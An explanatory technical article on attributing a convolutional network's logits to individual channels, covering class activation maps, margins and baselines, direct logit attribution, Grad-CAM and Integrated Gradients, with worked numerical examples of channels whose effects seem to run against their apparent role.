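# Attributing a Convolutional Network's Output to Its Channels, and Explaining Channels That Act Against Their Apparent Role

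## What a channel is and what it means for one to act against its role

A convolutional neural network is a program that passes an image, or any other grid of numbers, through layers of small learned filters to produce a set of scores. Each filter produces its own grid of numbers, called a channel, and researchers often try to work out what a given channel is for, sometimes with puzzling results. For example, one network steers a simulated mouse through mazes towards cheese. A channel near its output is most active when the way to the cheese leads up, and that activity pushes the mouse up. Yet when the cheese is in the bottom right corner, the mouse finds it more often after researchers set that channel to zero.

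### From an image patch to a score

A filter is a small block of weights, which are numbers the network adjusts during training, plus one more number called the bias. The network lays the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, and adds up the products and the bias. It then moves the filter along and repeats the calculation. Suppose a grey image is three pixels high and six wide, and every row is 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 0. The filter is 3×3, every row of it is −1, 0, 1, and its bias is −2. Over the first three columns, each row gives 5 − 1 = 4, so the three rows give 12, and the bias brings the total to 10. Across its four positions the filter gives 10, 10, −2 and −17, so its output is highest where the image gets brighter from left to right.

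Most networks then apply a ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which replaces every negative number with zero. The four values become 10, 10, 0 and 0. These are the activations, and the grid they form is the channel (a single row here, because the image is only as tall as the filter). This step loses information, because a flat region and a strong edge in the opposite direction both become zero. Many networks then apply pooling, which shrinks the grid by summarising neighbouring values. Max pooling keeps the largest value in each window, so windows of two leave 10 and 0.

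Real filters are deeper than this one. A colour image has three channels and a filter spans all of them, so a 5×5 filter has 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 weights and a bias (Le and Borji, 2017, *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons*). In later layers, a filter usually spans every channel of the layer before it. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on picturing what parts of a network respond to, writes a single neuron as layer[x, y, z] and a whole channel as layer[:, :, z], where a colon stands for every position. Many papers call either one a "unit".

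Some networks, including ResNet-50, also have residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. If the block computes F(x) from its input x, it passes on x + F(x). A value from an early layer can therefore reach the end of the network by many routes, through later filters or around them, and later blocks can add to it or subtract from it.

The final layers compute scores from the channels. AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that several studies below examine, ends in three fully connected layers, in which every unit takes a weighted sum of all the outputs of the previous layer. The last layer has 1,000 units, one per class, and its raw scores are called logits. An agent that plays a game has one logit per action instead. The softmax function converts logits z into probabilities by $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$.

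Suppose the small network above has two classes, cat and dog, and its final layer multiplies the channel's pooled activation of 10 by −0.3 for cat and by 0.2 for dog. The channel then adds −3 to the cat logit and 2 to the dog logit. If the rest of the network adds 4 for cat and 1 for dog, the totals are 1 and 3, and the softmax gives dog a probability of 88%. With the channel set to zero, the totals are 4 and 1, and cat gets 95%. The activation is the same for both classes, so the signs of the final-layer weights determine which class the channel helps.

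The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A channel can thus raise the cat logit and still make "cat" less probable, if it raises the dog logit by more. It is therefore often safer to measure a channel's effect on a margin, the logit of one class or action minus the logit of a rival. *Feature Visualization* describes a practical version of this problem, in which the easiest way to adjust an image to raise one class's probability is often to make the other classes unlikely.

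### What drives a channel and what the channel drives

A neuron's receptive field, in the strict sense that Le and Borji use, is the region of the previous layer that feeds into it. They call the region of the original image that can influence it the effective receptive field, though many writers use the shorter name for both. Its width grows from layer to layer:

$$R_k = R_{k-1} + (f_k - 1)\, s_1 s_2 \cdots s_{k-1}, \qquad R_0 = 1,$$

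where f is the width of a layer's filter or pooling window and s is its stride, the number of steps it moves at a time. In a network for estimating human poses, the first three layers (a 9-pixel filter, a 2-pixel pooling window with stride 2, another 9-pixel filter) give widths of 9, 10 and 26 pixels. By the eleventh layer the width is 400.

Conversely, a neuron's projective field is the set of neurons that receive its output. With 3×3 filters that move one step at a time, a neuron feeds 3×3 positions in every channel of the next layer, so it has 90 recipients if that layer has ten channels. The weights on those connections can differ in sign as well as size, and each recipient has its own projective field. Writers on attribution therefore often use the term more broadly, to mean all of a unit's effects on the final output.

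A unit's receptive field alone can badly mislead us about its function. Lehky and Sejnowski (1988), in *Network model of shape-from-shading*, trained a small, non-convolutional network to compute the curvature of surfaces from their shading. According to the fuller account in Sejnowski and Lehky (1987), *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing*, the network had 122 input units, 27 hidden units and 24 output units, and learned from 2,000 images of smoothly curved surfaces. Most of the hidden units came to prefer light and dark bars at a particular angle, much like the cells in visual cortex that physiologists commonly take for edge or bar detectors. But the training images had no sharp edges. When the two researchers examined the outgoing connections, they found that some units carried the direction of greatest curvature and others distinguished bulges from hollows. They wrote that a hidden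 unit's function was "only revealed when its outputs were examined". In a network with a single hidden layer, the projective field can be read directly from the weights. In a deep network, the path from a channel to the output runs through many more layers, and which routes are open depends on the input.

An activation map, the usual picture of a channel at work, shows only the receptive-field side. The network computes the map before applying any later weights, so flipping the sign of every later weight would not change it. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) make the same point about ReLU networks in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*. ReLU activations are never negative, but contributions (the signed shares of an output that a method assigns to units) can be, so a highly active unit may be reducing the output.

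### How people decide what a channel is for

A channel's apparent role is what it seems to do, judged from the inputs that activate it or the labels it correlates with. The simplest way to find it is to collect the images that activate the channel most and see what they have in common. Under one well-known criterion, a channel is a detector if more than 75% of its top 60 images show the same thing.

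Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, applied a version of this test to AlexNet. In one of the fully connected layers they found a unit with Monarch butterflies in 59 of its top 60 images. But 72 of the 1,241 Monarch images in the data did not activate the unit at all. At the threshold that best balanced hits against false alarms, more than 99% of the images selected were of something else. This is partly because Monarchs made up fewer than two in every thousand images, so even a good detector would have produced many false alarms. The missed butterflies are a more serious problem for the label. Top images show only a unit's highest activations, but the network uses its lower activations too.

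A second approach is to generate an image that strongly activates the channel. Starting from random noise, a program repeatedly changes the pixels in whatever direction raises the channel's activation, under constraints that keep high-frequency patterns from dominating the picture. *Feature Visualization* argues that this separates what causes a channel to respond from what merely accompanies the cause in photographs. It also shows that a single generated image can mislead. One channel's image suggested the tops of dogs' heads, but when the program had to produce several different images, they indicated that the channel responds mostly to fur texture. The photographs that activated it included one of a spoon with similar colour and texture. Other channels respond to things with no evident connection, such as cats, foxes and cars; researchers call these channels polysemantic.

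Researchers disagree about how far to trust synthetic images. When Gale and colleagues showed volunteers such images for AlexNet's last convolutional layer, only 4.3% of the channels had images in which at least 80% of viewers agreed there was a recognisable object. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) reports a more favourable result. Participants had to pick which of two photographs would activate a channel more strongly. They performed well above chance when given synthetic images, but better when given photographs that strongly activated the channel.

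*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) challenges the use of synthetic images to explain units. The researchers rewired a network so that the synthetic image for a unit that responds to feathers in photographs showed a donut. They also studied an unaltered network, Inception-V1, comparing the activations caused by a class's synthetic image with those caused by photographs of that class. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the two differed about as much as activations from photographs of unrelated classes. This comparison used images made for the network's final units, whose proper class is known, so it does not directly test images made for channels in earlier layers. Still, the paper's advice seems sound. It recommends using synthetic images alongside real examples to form a guess, but not to confirm one.

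The remaining approach correlates a channel's activation with labels. One index of class selectivity compares a unit's mean activation on class A with its mean on everything else, $(\mu_A - \mu_{\neg A}) / (\mu_A + \mu_{\neg A})$. Network dissection, described in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), also uses location. It marks the positions where a channel's activation is in its top 1% and those where a separate program detects a given concept, then divides the area of their overlap by the area of their union. The channel gets the label of whichever of 1,825 concepts has the highest ratio.

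In a network trained to classify scenes without any airplane labels, channel 150 of the last convolutional layer was identified as an airplane detector with a ratio of 9.0%. A simple threshold on the channel's peak activation distinguished airplanes from other objects in a different dataset with 85.6% balanced accuracy. The ratio can be low despite this accuracy because a coarse grid can locate an airplane but trace its outline badly. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), a philosophical chapter, criticizes the method's 4% cut-off for calling a channel a detector. It also notes that as many as 37 channels in one ResNet match "airplane", which makes it hard to say that any one of them represents the concept.

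These approaches can disagree about the same channel. For channel 183 in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, Gale and colleagues report that people looking at the synthetic images said "dogs", the most activating photograph was of a flat-coated retriever, and the selectivity index gave "monitor". It therefore helps to check how a channel was assigned its role before calling its effect surprising.

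All of them are also limited because they look only at what goes into the channel. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* proposes that a unit should count as representing a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and also plays that concept's part in the prediction. The usual methods test only the first condition. Researchers have found the same limitation in work on language models. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) found that descriptions based on activating inputs fail to capture what a feature does to the model's output, and that combining input and output evidence worked best. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) gives each feature two separate scores, one for its relation to the input and one for its relation to the output.

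### Reversed, harmful and idle channels

Several different findings can lead someone to say that a channel acts against its role, and they call for different explanations.

The simplest case is a reversed effect, in which the channel lowers the output it seems to support. In the cat and dog example, if photographs of cats contain more left-to-right brightening than photographs of dogs, the channel's activity will correlate with cats. It will then look like a cat detector, even though its weight on the cat logit is −0.3. The network may still be working properly, because the negative weight can correct for other channels that raise the cat logit too much when these edges are present. To establish a reversed effect, one needs the sign of the channel's contribution to a logit or margin and the baseline used to measure it.

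The maze channel, by contrast, has an effect that is harmful but not reversed. Its apparent role is to push the mouse up, and it does, but in some mazes up is the wrong way. Its effect on the logits has the expected sign, and only the result is surprising. That result depends on the choice of mazes, so a channel may help on one set and hurt on another. An improvement after removing a channel does not by itself show whether the channel's effect was reversed or had the expected sign. Bau and colleagues found, for instance, that removing the channels least important to a scene class can improve accuracy on that class. Those channels could have been pushing the right logit down or a wrong one up.

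Some channels are active, often on something recognisable, but seem to do nothing. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* cites cases in which removing seemingly meaningful units had little or no effect on performance. Some channels may be irrelevant to the output in question. Melander and colleagues give the example of edges and textures that help to identify an object in one place but also appear elsewhere in the image, where they activate the same units without helping to identify the object. The network may also have spare capacity. Sejnowski and Lehky needed only about 20 of their 27 hidden units and could delete the rest without loss, though those units had never developed a pattern of connections. In other networks, a second channel may perform the same function, or a channel's positive effects at some positions may cancel its negative effects at others.

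Sometimes the measurement is too coarse to detect a channel's effect. Accuracy changes only when the top-scoring class changes, so a channel whose removal cuts a margin from 6 to 2 will appear to have no effect.

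## Dividing the output exactly when the last step is linear

Many image classifiers, including ResNet-50, finish with two simple steps. They average each channel of the last convolutional layer over all its positions, then apply one linear layer to the averages. For these final channels, we can work out each one's effect on a logit directly from the weights, with no approximation. Write f_k(x, y) for the activation of channel k at position (x, y), N for the number of positions and a_k for the average, or pooled activation. The logit for class c is

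$$z_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{c,k}\, a_k, \qquad a_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y),$$

where w_{c,k} is the weight from channel k to class c and b_c is the bias. Channel k contributes w_{c,k} a_k, and these contributions plus the bias add up to the logit. For the margin between classes c and d, the channel's contribution is (w_{c,k} − w_{d,k}) a_k.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used this algebra to find which parts of an image support a class. Averaging and weighting are both sums, so their order can be swapped:

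$$z_c - b_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y} M_c(x,y), \qquad M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_{c,k}\, f_k(x,y).$$

The grid M_c is called a class activation map, and the method is called class activation mapping. Zhou and colleagues summed over positions instead of averaging, which only rescales the weights, and they set the bias to zero because the bias hardly affected accuracy. For a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" was strongest on the round upper part and the map for "palace" was strongest on the flat lower part.

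AlexNet and VGGnet, two of the networks they used, did not end this way, so they replaced the last layers with a new convolutional layer, average pooling and a linear layer, then trained the altered networks further on 1.3 million images. In most cases this lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points. AlexNet's error rose more, from 42.6% to 51.1%, but adding two more convolutional layers brought it down to 44.9%. The exact split therefore applies to the altered networks, which may use their channels differently from the originals. It is also exact only on the final grid, which was 14×14 for VGGnet. Enlarging the map to the size of the photograph makes it easier to read, but each activation can depend on pixels well outside the area it is drawn over.

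A class activation map adds all the channels together, so it hides any cancellation between them. In *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, Shu (2026) tried to picture what cancels by turning each final channel into an image. Shu passed the channel's activations backwards through the network, with a learned rescaling at each stage, then combined the images using the weights for the top class. The channels with positive weights together produced a picture of the whole scene, and so did those with negative weights. Adding the two pictures gave a result much more concentrated on the bird or pet in the foreground. A negative weight may therefore help to subtract background that many channels share, even if the channel is often active when the class is present. This evidence is indirect, because the rescaling removes information about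 how strongly each channel was active, and the pictures don't show the channels' actual contributions to the logit.

### Logits, margins and probabilities

Suppose a classifier has three final channels, two classes and no biases, and an image produces these values:

| Channel | Pooled activation | Cat weight | Dog weight | Added to cat logit | Added to dog logit | Added to cat margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
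| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.8 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 1.0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1.0 |
| Total | | | | 2.7 | 0.7 | 2.0 |

A margin of 2.0 gives cat a probability of 0.88. Channel 2 raises the cat logit, but it raises the dog logit more, so setting it to zero increases the probability of cat to 0.93. Channel 3 lowers the cat logit, but it lowers the dog logit more, so setting it to zero reduces the probability of cat to 0.73.

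A contribution to a single logit is partly arbitrary. If we add 0.6 to both of channel 3's weights, they become 0.1 for cat and −0.9 for dog. The channel now raises the cat logit, yet the probabilities are unchanged for every image. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) separates out this kind of offset in language models, which have one logit for each token (a word or piece of a word). The paper expresses each token's output weights as an average over tokens plus features that several tokens can share. The average contributes to individual logits but cancels out in every margin.

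A margin, the difference between two logits, also equals the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities, and *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) gives this as a reason for using it. Contributions to a margin add, whereas a channel's effect on a probability depends on the other channels' contributions. Here, channel 3's contribution of 1.0 raises the probability of cat from 0.73 to 0.88. If the other channels already gave a margin of 4, the same contribution would raise it only from 0.982 to 0.993.

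With more than two classes, a channel's contribution depends on which rival class we compare against. A channel can raise the logit for cat relative to dog but lower it relative to fox, and its effect on the probability of cat then depends on the probability the network assigns to each rival. A single logit is a sensible target when each class has its own yes-or-no output and no softmax connects them.

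### Measuring from a baseline

The table measures each contribution from an activation of zero. We could start from any other baseline, the reference value against which we measure a contribution. If the baseline for channel k is r_k, its contribution becomes

$$w_{c,k}\,(a_k - r_k),$$

and the contributions add up to the difference between the actual logit and the logit at the baseline. This property is called completeness. Because the readout (the step that turns the final channels into logits) is linear, the formula also gives the exact change we would see if we replaced the channel's pooled activation with r_k.

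Suppose channel 3 has an average activation of 1.4 over the dataset. Measured from this average instead of zero, its contribution to the cat margin is (1.0 − 1.4) × 1.0 = −0.4 rather than 1.0. The contribution from zero measures how much the channel's activity favours cat compared with no activity, while the contribution from the average measures how much this image's activation favours cat compared with a typical image's. Channel 3 still favours cat here, but less than usual. The total is still exact. With channel 3 at 1.4 and the others at zero, the margin is 1.4, and adding the contributions of 1.6, −0.6 and −0.4 brings it to 2.0.

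With average pooling after a ReLU, a channel's pooled activation is never negative. On every image, its contribution measured from zero therefore has the same sign as the difference between its two weights. If we measure from the dataset average instead, the sign changes whenever the activation crosses that average. A channel may therefore appear to help on some images and hurt on others only because of the choice of baseline.

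Some effects stop seeming counterintuitive once we state the target and baseline. Channel 2 can support the cat logit and still make cat less probable, and channel 3's contribution can be 1.0 or −0.4 depending on the baseline. But changing the baseline doesn't change the weights, so each additional unit of activity in channel 2 always reduces the margin of cat over dog by 0.4. If the images that activate channel 2 most turned out to be cats, we would still need to explain why.

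### Readouts that keep track of position

Some networks do not average their final channels. They flatten them into one long list, giving each position its own weight:

$$z_c = b_c + \sum_k \sum_{x,y} w_{c,k,x,y}\, f_k(x,y).$$

A readout with a separate weight for each position suits tasks where location matters, such as choosing where to play in Go, and the program Leela Zero has a readout of this kind. The split is still exact, but a channel can raise the logit at one position and lower it at another. Suppose a channel has an activation of 3 in the top left, where its weight is 0.5, and 2 in the bottom right, where its weight is −0.7. It contributes 1.5 and −1.4, a total of 0.1. Removing the whole channel would therefore lower the logit by only 0.1, although removing its top-left activation alone would lower it by 1.5. The sign of the channel's total contribution can also vary between images,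 even with a baseline of zero, because the same pattern may appear in different places.

### Splitting a channel's activation by block

In a residual network, we can also ask where a final activation came from. If no other step comes between the blocks, the final activations are

$$h_L = h_0 + F_1 + F_2 + \dots + F_L,$$

where h_0 is the input to the first block and F_l is what block l adds. A linear readout can be applied to each term separately. Suppose channel 3's activation of 1.0 consists of 0.4 from h_0, 1.1 from the first block and −0.5 from the second. Its weight on the cat margin is 1.0, so these are also the contributions to the margin. The second block has partly undone the work of the first.

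Researchers use this method, called direct logit attribution, mainly on transformers, the networks behind most language models. It builds on *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which describes how a transformer's components pass information to one another by adding to a running total called the residual stream. A related technique, the logit lens, applies the final readout to the running total at an intermediate layer. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents the logit lens as showing the combined effect of the layers so far, and direct logit attribution as isolating one layer or component. In the example, the lens gives 0.4, then 1.5, then 1.0, and each block's contribution is the change from one reading to the next.

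Before the logit lens, Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017) used a similar method on convolutional networks. In *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, they attached the final classifier after each block in the last stage of several residual networks. Accuracy rose gradually from block to block, which suggests these blocks refine a shared representation. They could not do this at every depth of their main network, because the number of channels changes between stages. Their classifier also applied a ReLU before pooling, so the changes in its logits were not exact contributions.

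Even where the dimensions match, the final readout may not suit earlier layers. In one example from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), the logit lens did not produce interpretable predictions before layer 21 of the language model GPT-Neo-2.7B, but a version with a learned adjustment for each layer did.

Direct logit attribution also leaves out the effect a component has through later layers. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, divides the effect of an attention head, a component that moves information between positions in a text, into a direct term and an indirect term. The direct term is what the head's own output adds to the logits, and the indirect term is what later layers add after receiving that output.

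The omission can be serious. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, studied a four-layer language model in which six attention heads in the third layer largely erased the output of one head in the first. On average, they offset about 61% of that head's apparent contribution to the margin between the model's top two predictions. The researchers also wrote four prompts on which the first-layer head seemed to favour the correct next word, such as "bottom" after a phrase about the top of a cupboard. When they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its measured contribution barely changed, so the head could not have been using the prompt to choose the word. The choice of baseline also matters, because a contribution that is always about the same would be close to zero if measured from its average over many texts.

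### What breaks exactness

In many convolutional residual networks, a ReLU follows each addition, so the simple sum over blocks does not give the final value. Suppose a channel starts at 0.4, one block adds −1.0 and the next adds 1.0. The plain sum is 0.4, but the first ReLU turns −0.6 into zero, so the final value is 1.0. The sum becomes correct if we credit the first block with −0.4, the change that occurred, but that number includes the effect of the ReLU.

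Bu and Gandelsman faced this problem in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025), which studies CLIP, a network that matches images with text. They restricted their analysis to the last block, whose channels they could split exactly by attention head and position. When they held 80% of the channel–head pairs at their average values, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, fell by only about 5%. Their sum treats the attention weights as fixed, but the network computes those weights from the same channels, so removing one channel can change how much every other channel contributes.

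If a network normalises its activations before the readout, the contributions can sum exactly to the logit and still not predict the effect of removing a block. Batch normalisation, the usual kind in convolutional networks, doesn't cause this problem after training, because it then multiplies and shifts each channel by fixed amounts. Other kinds rescale the activations by an amount that depends on the input. Suppose the final activations are (3, 4), the network divides them by their length of 5, and the weights are 1 and 0.5. The logit is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0. If one block supplied half of each activation, its contribution is 0.5. But removing that block would leave activations of (1.5, 2), which normalise to the same values, so the logit would still be 1.0.

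This happens in practice. *READ* (2026), a study of video classifiers, found that 32–44% of the readout direction (the vector of weights for a class) pointed along the activations themselves. A small change in that direction alters only the activations' length and does not change the logit. A nonlinear step after the readout also prevents an exact split. He and colleagues left two Gemma-4 models out of one comparison because those models pass their logits through a function that limits extreme values.

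A sum that is exact for the network as it ran may not predict the output when a block is removed, because later blocks then receive different inputs. *Do ResNets Route?* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ResNet-18 with all 256 combinations of its eight blocks switched on or off. For two blocks, the interaction is the output with both, minus the output with each alone, plus the output with neither. Extending this to larger groups gives a set of terms that add up exactly to the logits. The squared size of these terms, totalled for each group size, was greatest for groups of five blocks in ResNet-18 and groups of ten in the 16-block ResNet-34, partly because there are more medium-sized groups than small ones. Still, a block's effect depends on which others are running, so no single number can describe it.

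Channels in earlier layers raise the same problem, since nonlinear layers separate them from the output. *CHIP* (Cui, Wang and Wang, 2019) fits an approximate linear split instead. It switches off random sets of channels in a chosen layer and finds weights that make a weighted sum of the remaining pooled activations match the network's predictions as closely as possible. Unlike Zhou and colleagues' method, this doesn't require changing the network, but the contributions no longer add up exactly to the output.

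We can also keep an exact sum by fixing every ReLU in the state it took for a particular image, either passing its input on or blocking it. The network is then linear for that image, and *A Tour of Convolutional Networks Guided by Linear Interpreters* (2019) used this to divide the scores of VGG-19 into contributions from each layer's biases. The division holds only while those states stay the same, so the contributions no longer predict the result if removing a channel switches some of the later ReLUs on or off.

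## Attribution through nonlinear layers

A channel in the middle of a network has no single weight that converts its activation into an effect on a logit, because there are nonlinear layers between the channel and the logit. Most methods use a gradient in place of that weight, which is the rate at which the logit changes as the activation changes. They differ mainly in whether they measure the gradient only at the image being explained or at many points between that image and a baseline.

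### Gradient times activation

Write f_k(p) for the activation of channel k at position p, and z for the target, which may be a logit or a margin. The simplest method multiplies each activation by its gradient and adds up the products over all positions:

$$G_k = \sum_p f_k(p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial f_k(p)}.$$

This gives one signed number per channel. Computing these numbers takes one forward pass to record the activations and one backward pass to find all the gradients. To measure from a baseline other than zero, we subtract the baseline activation from f_k(p) before multiplying. If everything after the layer is linear, the gradients are the weights, and the method gives the exact split described in the previous section.

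When later layers are nonlinear, the result can have a surprising sign. Consider a layer with one channel and one position, whose activation is a, and suppose the rest of the network computes

$$y = 2a - \mathrm{ReLU}(3a - 3).$$

The channel directly adds 2 to the output per unit of its activation a. Once a passes 1, the channel also activates a later neuron that subtracts 3 from the output per unit of a above 1. At a = 2, the output is 4 − 3 = 1 and the gradient is 2 − 3 = −1, so gradient times activation is −2. But setting the channel to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, which suggests a contribution of +1.

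Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. A small increase in a would lower the output, and so would removing the channel. Halving the activation to 1 would raise the output to 2, its maximum. A researcher might therefore call the channel harmful after dampening it but helpful after removing it.

The bias inside the ReLU accounts for the gap between −2 and the actual output. If we fix the ReLU in its active state, as *A Tour of Convolutional Networks Guided by Linear Interpreters* did, the output is 2a − (3a − 3) = −a + 3. At a = 2, the channel contributes −2 and the bias contributes +3. Gradient times activation leaves out the bias, so its contributions may not add up to the output. They can also be too large. For example, at a = 1.1, ReLU(a − 1) is only 0.1, but the method attributes 1.1 to the channel.

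The opposite error occurs when the output has stopped responding to the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, which researchers call saturation. At x = 2, the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit for the rise.

### Grad-CAM's channel weights

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, used gradients to extend class activation mapping to networks that do not end in average pooling and a linear layer. Their method needs no retraining. It averages a channel's gradients over its N positions to get a weight, then adds up the weighted channels and applies a ReLU:

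$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_p \frac{\partial z}{\partial f_k(p)}, \qquad M(p) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k f_k(p)\Big).$$

In the networks Zhou and colleagues studied, α_k equals the final-layer weight up to a constant factor, so the map is a class activation map with its negative values set to zero.

Grad-CAM averages a channel's gradients before multiplying by the activations, so each activation is no longer multiplied by the gradient at its own position. Suppose the previous section's channel has only two positions, with activations of 3 and 2 and weights of 0.5 and −0.7. Gradient times activation gives its exact contribution to the logit, 0.1. Grad-CAM's weight is the average, −0.1, and multiplying it by the total activation of 5 gives −0.5. Grad-CAM therefore gives a negative weight to a channel that slightly raises the logit.

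The final ReLU also discards every position where the negative channels outweigh the positive ones. Because it comes after the sum over channels, a channel with a negative weight can still reduce the map where the total stays positive. Selvaraju and colleagues wanted to show only evidence for the chosen class, and reasoned that negative positions probably belong to other classes. They also found that maps made without the ReLU located objects less accurately.

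Applying the ReLU is sensible for finding objects, but it hides evidence against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues recover some of this evidence with a second map, made by reversing the sign of every gradient before applying the ReLU. This map highlights regions whose removal should make the network more confident in the class. Subtracting it from the original map gives the full signed sum. Like any class activation map, this sum hides cancellation between channels, so studying individual channels requires the products α_k f_k(p) before they are summed.

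To test faithfulness, the researchers compared their maps with how the score changed when they covered patches of the image. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation was 0.25, which is weak but higher than the 0.17 to 0.22 of the other methods they tested.

### Integrated Gradients and neuron conductance

To deal with saturation, Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input. For an image I and a baseline image I′, usually black, the path is I(t) = I′ + t(I − I′), with t going from 0 to 1. The contribution of pixel i is

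$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (I_i - I'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial z}{\partial I_i}\bigg|_{I(t)} dt.$$

We can apply the same calculation to the one-channel example by treating a as the input. The slope is 2 between a = 0 and a = 1, and −1 between a = 1 and a = 2, so the contribution is 2 − 1 = +1. This equals the effect of removing the channel.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, carried the method over to hidden units. They defined the conductance of a neuron with activation h as

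$$\mathrm{Cond}(h) = \sum_i (I_i - I'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial z}{\partial h}\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial I_i}\, dt.$$

The product of the two gradients measures how pixel i affects the output through this neuron. Summing this product over pixels gives the neuron's total, and summing these totals over the neurons of one filter gives a single number for the channel.

A simpler form comes from Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*. As t increases, pixel i changes at the rate I_i − I′_i. By the chain rule, the sum over pixels of (I_i − I′_i) ∂h/∂I_i is therefore just dh/dt, the rate at which the neuron's own activation changes. The contribution of channel k becomes

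$$C_k = \sum_p \int_0^1 \frac{\partial z}{\partial f_k(p)}\,\frac{d f_k(p)}{dt}\, dt.$$

Completeness follows in two lines. If every route from the image to the output passes through the layer, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \sum_k \sum_p \frac{\partial z}{\partial f_k(p)}\,\frac{d f_k(p)}{dt},$$

and integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives

$$z(I) - z(I') = \sum_k C_k.$$

The condition about routes matters in residual networks. If we measure only the channels inside a block, the connection around the block carries part of the effect, and the contributions sum to less than the full effect. We should therefore measure after the addition. The sharp corners of ReLUs are less of a concern. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that Integrated Gradients gives networks with ReLU and max functions the same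 contributions as smooth approximations of those networks.

In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum. It makes a series of images between the baseline and the photograph and runs the network on each. At every step, it multiplies each neuron's gradient by the change in its activation since the previous image, and adds up the products. This needs only one backward pass per step. The original implementation of conductance was slow enough that Dhamdhere and colleagues limited one of their tests to 100 images.

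Completeness can also be used to check whether there are enough steps. In the one-channel example, three equal steps of a give 1.33 − 0.67 − 0.67 = 0 instead of 1, while ten steps give exactly 1. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the true difference, and they recommend adding steps if the gap is larger.

The same algebra can also split each neuron's conductance among the separate paths that run through it, as Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) do in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*.

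### Redundant channels

In the one-channel example, Integrated Gradients had to agree with removal, because completeness gives the only channel the whole difference from the baseline. With two channels, the results can differ. Suppose the rest of the network computes

$$y = a + b - \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1).$$

The output is a + b, capped at 1, where a and b are the activations of two channels. At a = b = 1, removing either channel leaves the output at 1, and both gradients are zero. Integrated Gradients follows a straight path from a = b = 0, along which the gradient for each channel is 1 until both reach 0.5 and zero afterward. It therefore attributes 0.5 to each channel.

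| Measurement | y = 2a − ReLU(3a − 3), at a = 2 | y = a + b − ReLU(a + b − 1), at a = b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | −2 | 0 for each channel |
| Integrated Gradients from zero | 1 | 0.5 for each channel |
| Drop after removing one channel | 1 | 0 for each channel |
| Drop after removing every channel | 1 | 1 |

If we removed a and b one at a time, we might conclude that neither matters, even though the output depends on them entirely. Gradient times activation also gives zero, which would appear to confirm this. The 0.5 is a share of the two channels' combined effect, not a prediction of what would happen if we removed one of them.

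Removal has the opposite problem when an output needs several inputs at once. Sundararajan and colleagues consider min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Removing either input lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the two effects add up to 2, twice the output. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the path. The Shapley value, which averages an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could switch on, gives each input 0.5. Each result follows from its method's definition, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring Integrated Gradients to the Shapley value here is somewhat subjective.

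### Baselines, paths and noise

With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a contribution of zero, because the pixel does not change along the path. This is a problem if the network uses those pixels to recognise a blackbird. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) reviews several remedies, such as averaging the attributions from a black and a white baseline, or using many training images as baselines. The averaged attributions are still complete, but they add up to the difference between the output for the image and the average output for the baselines.

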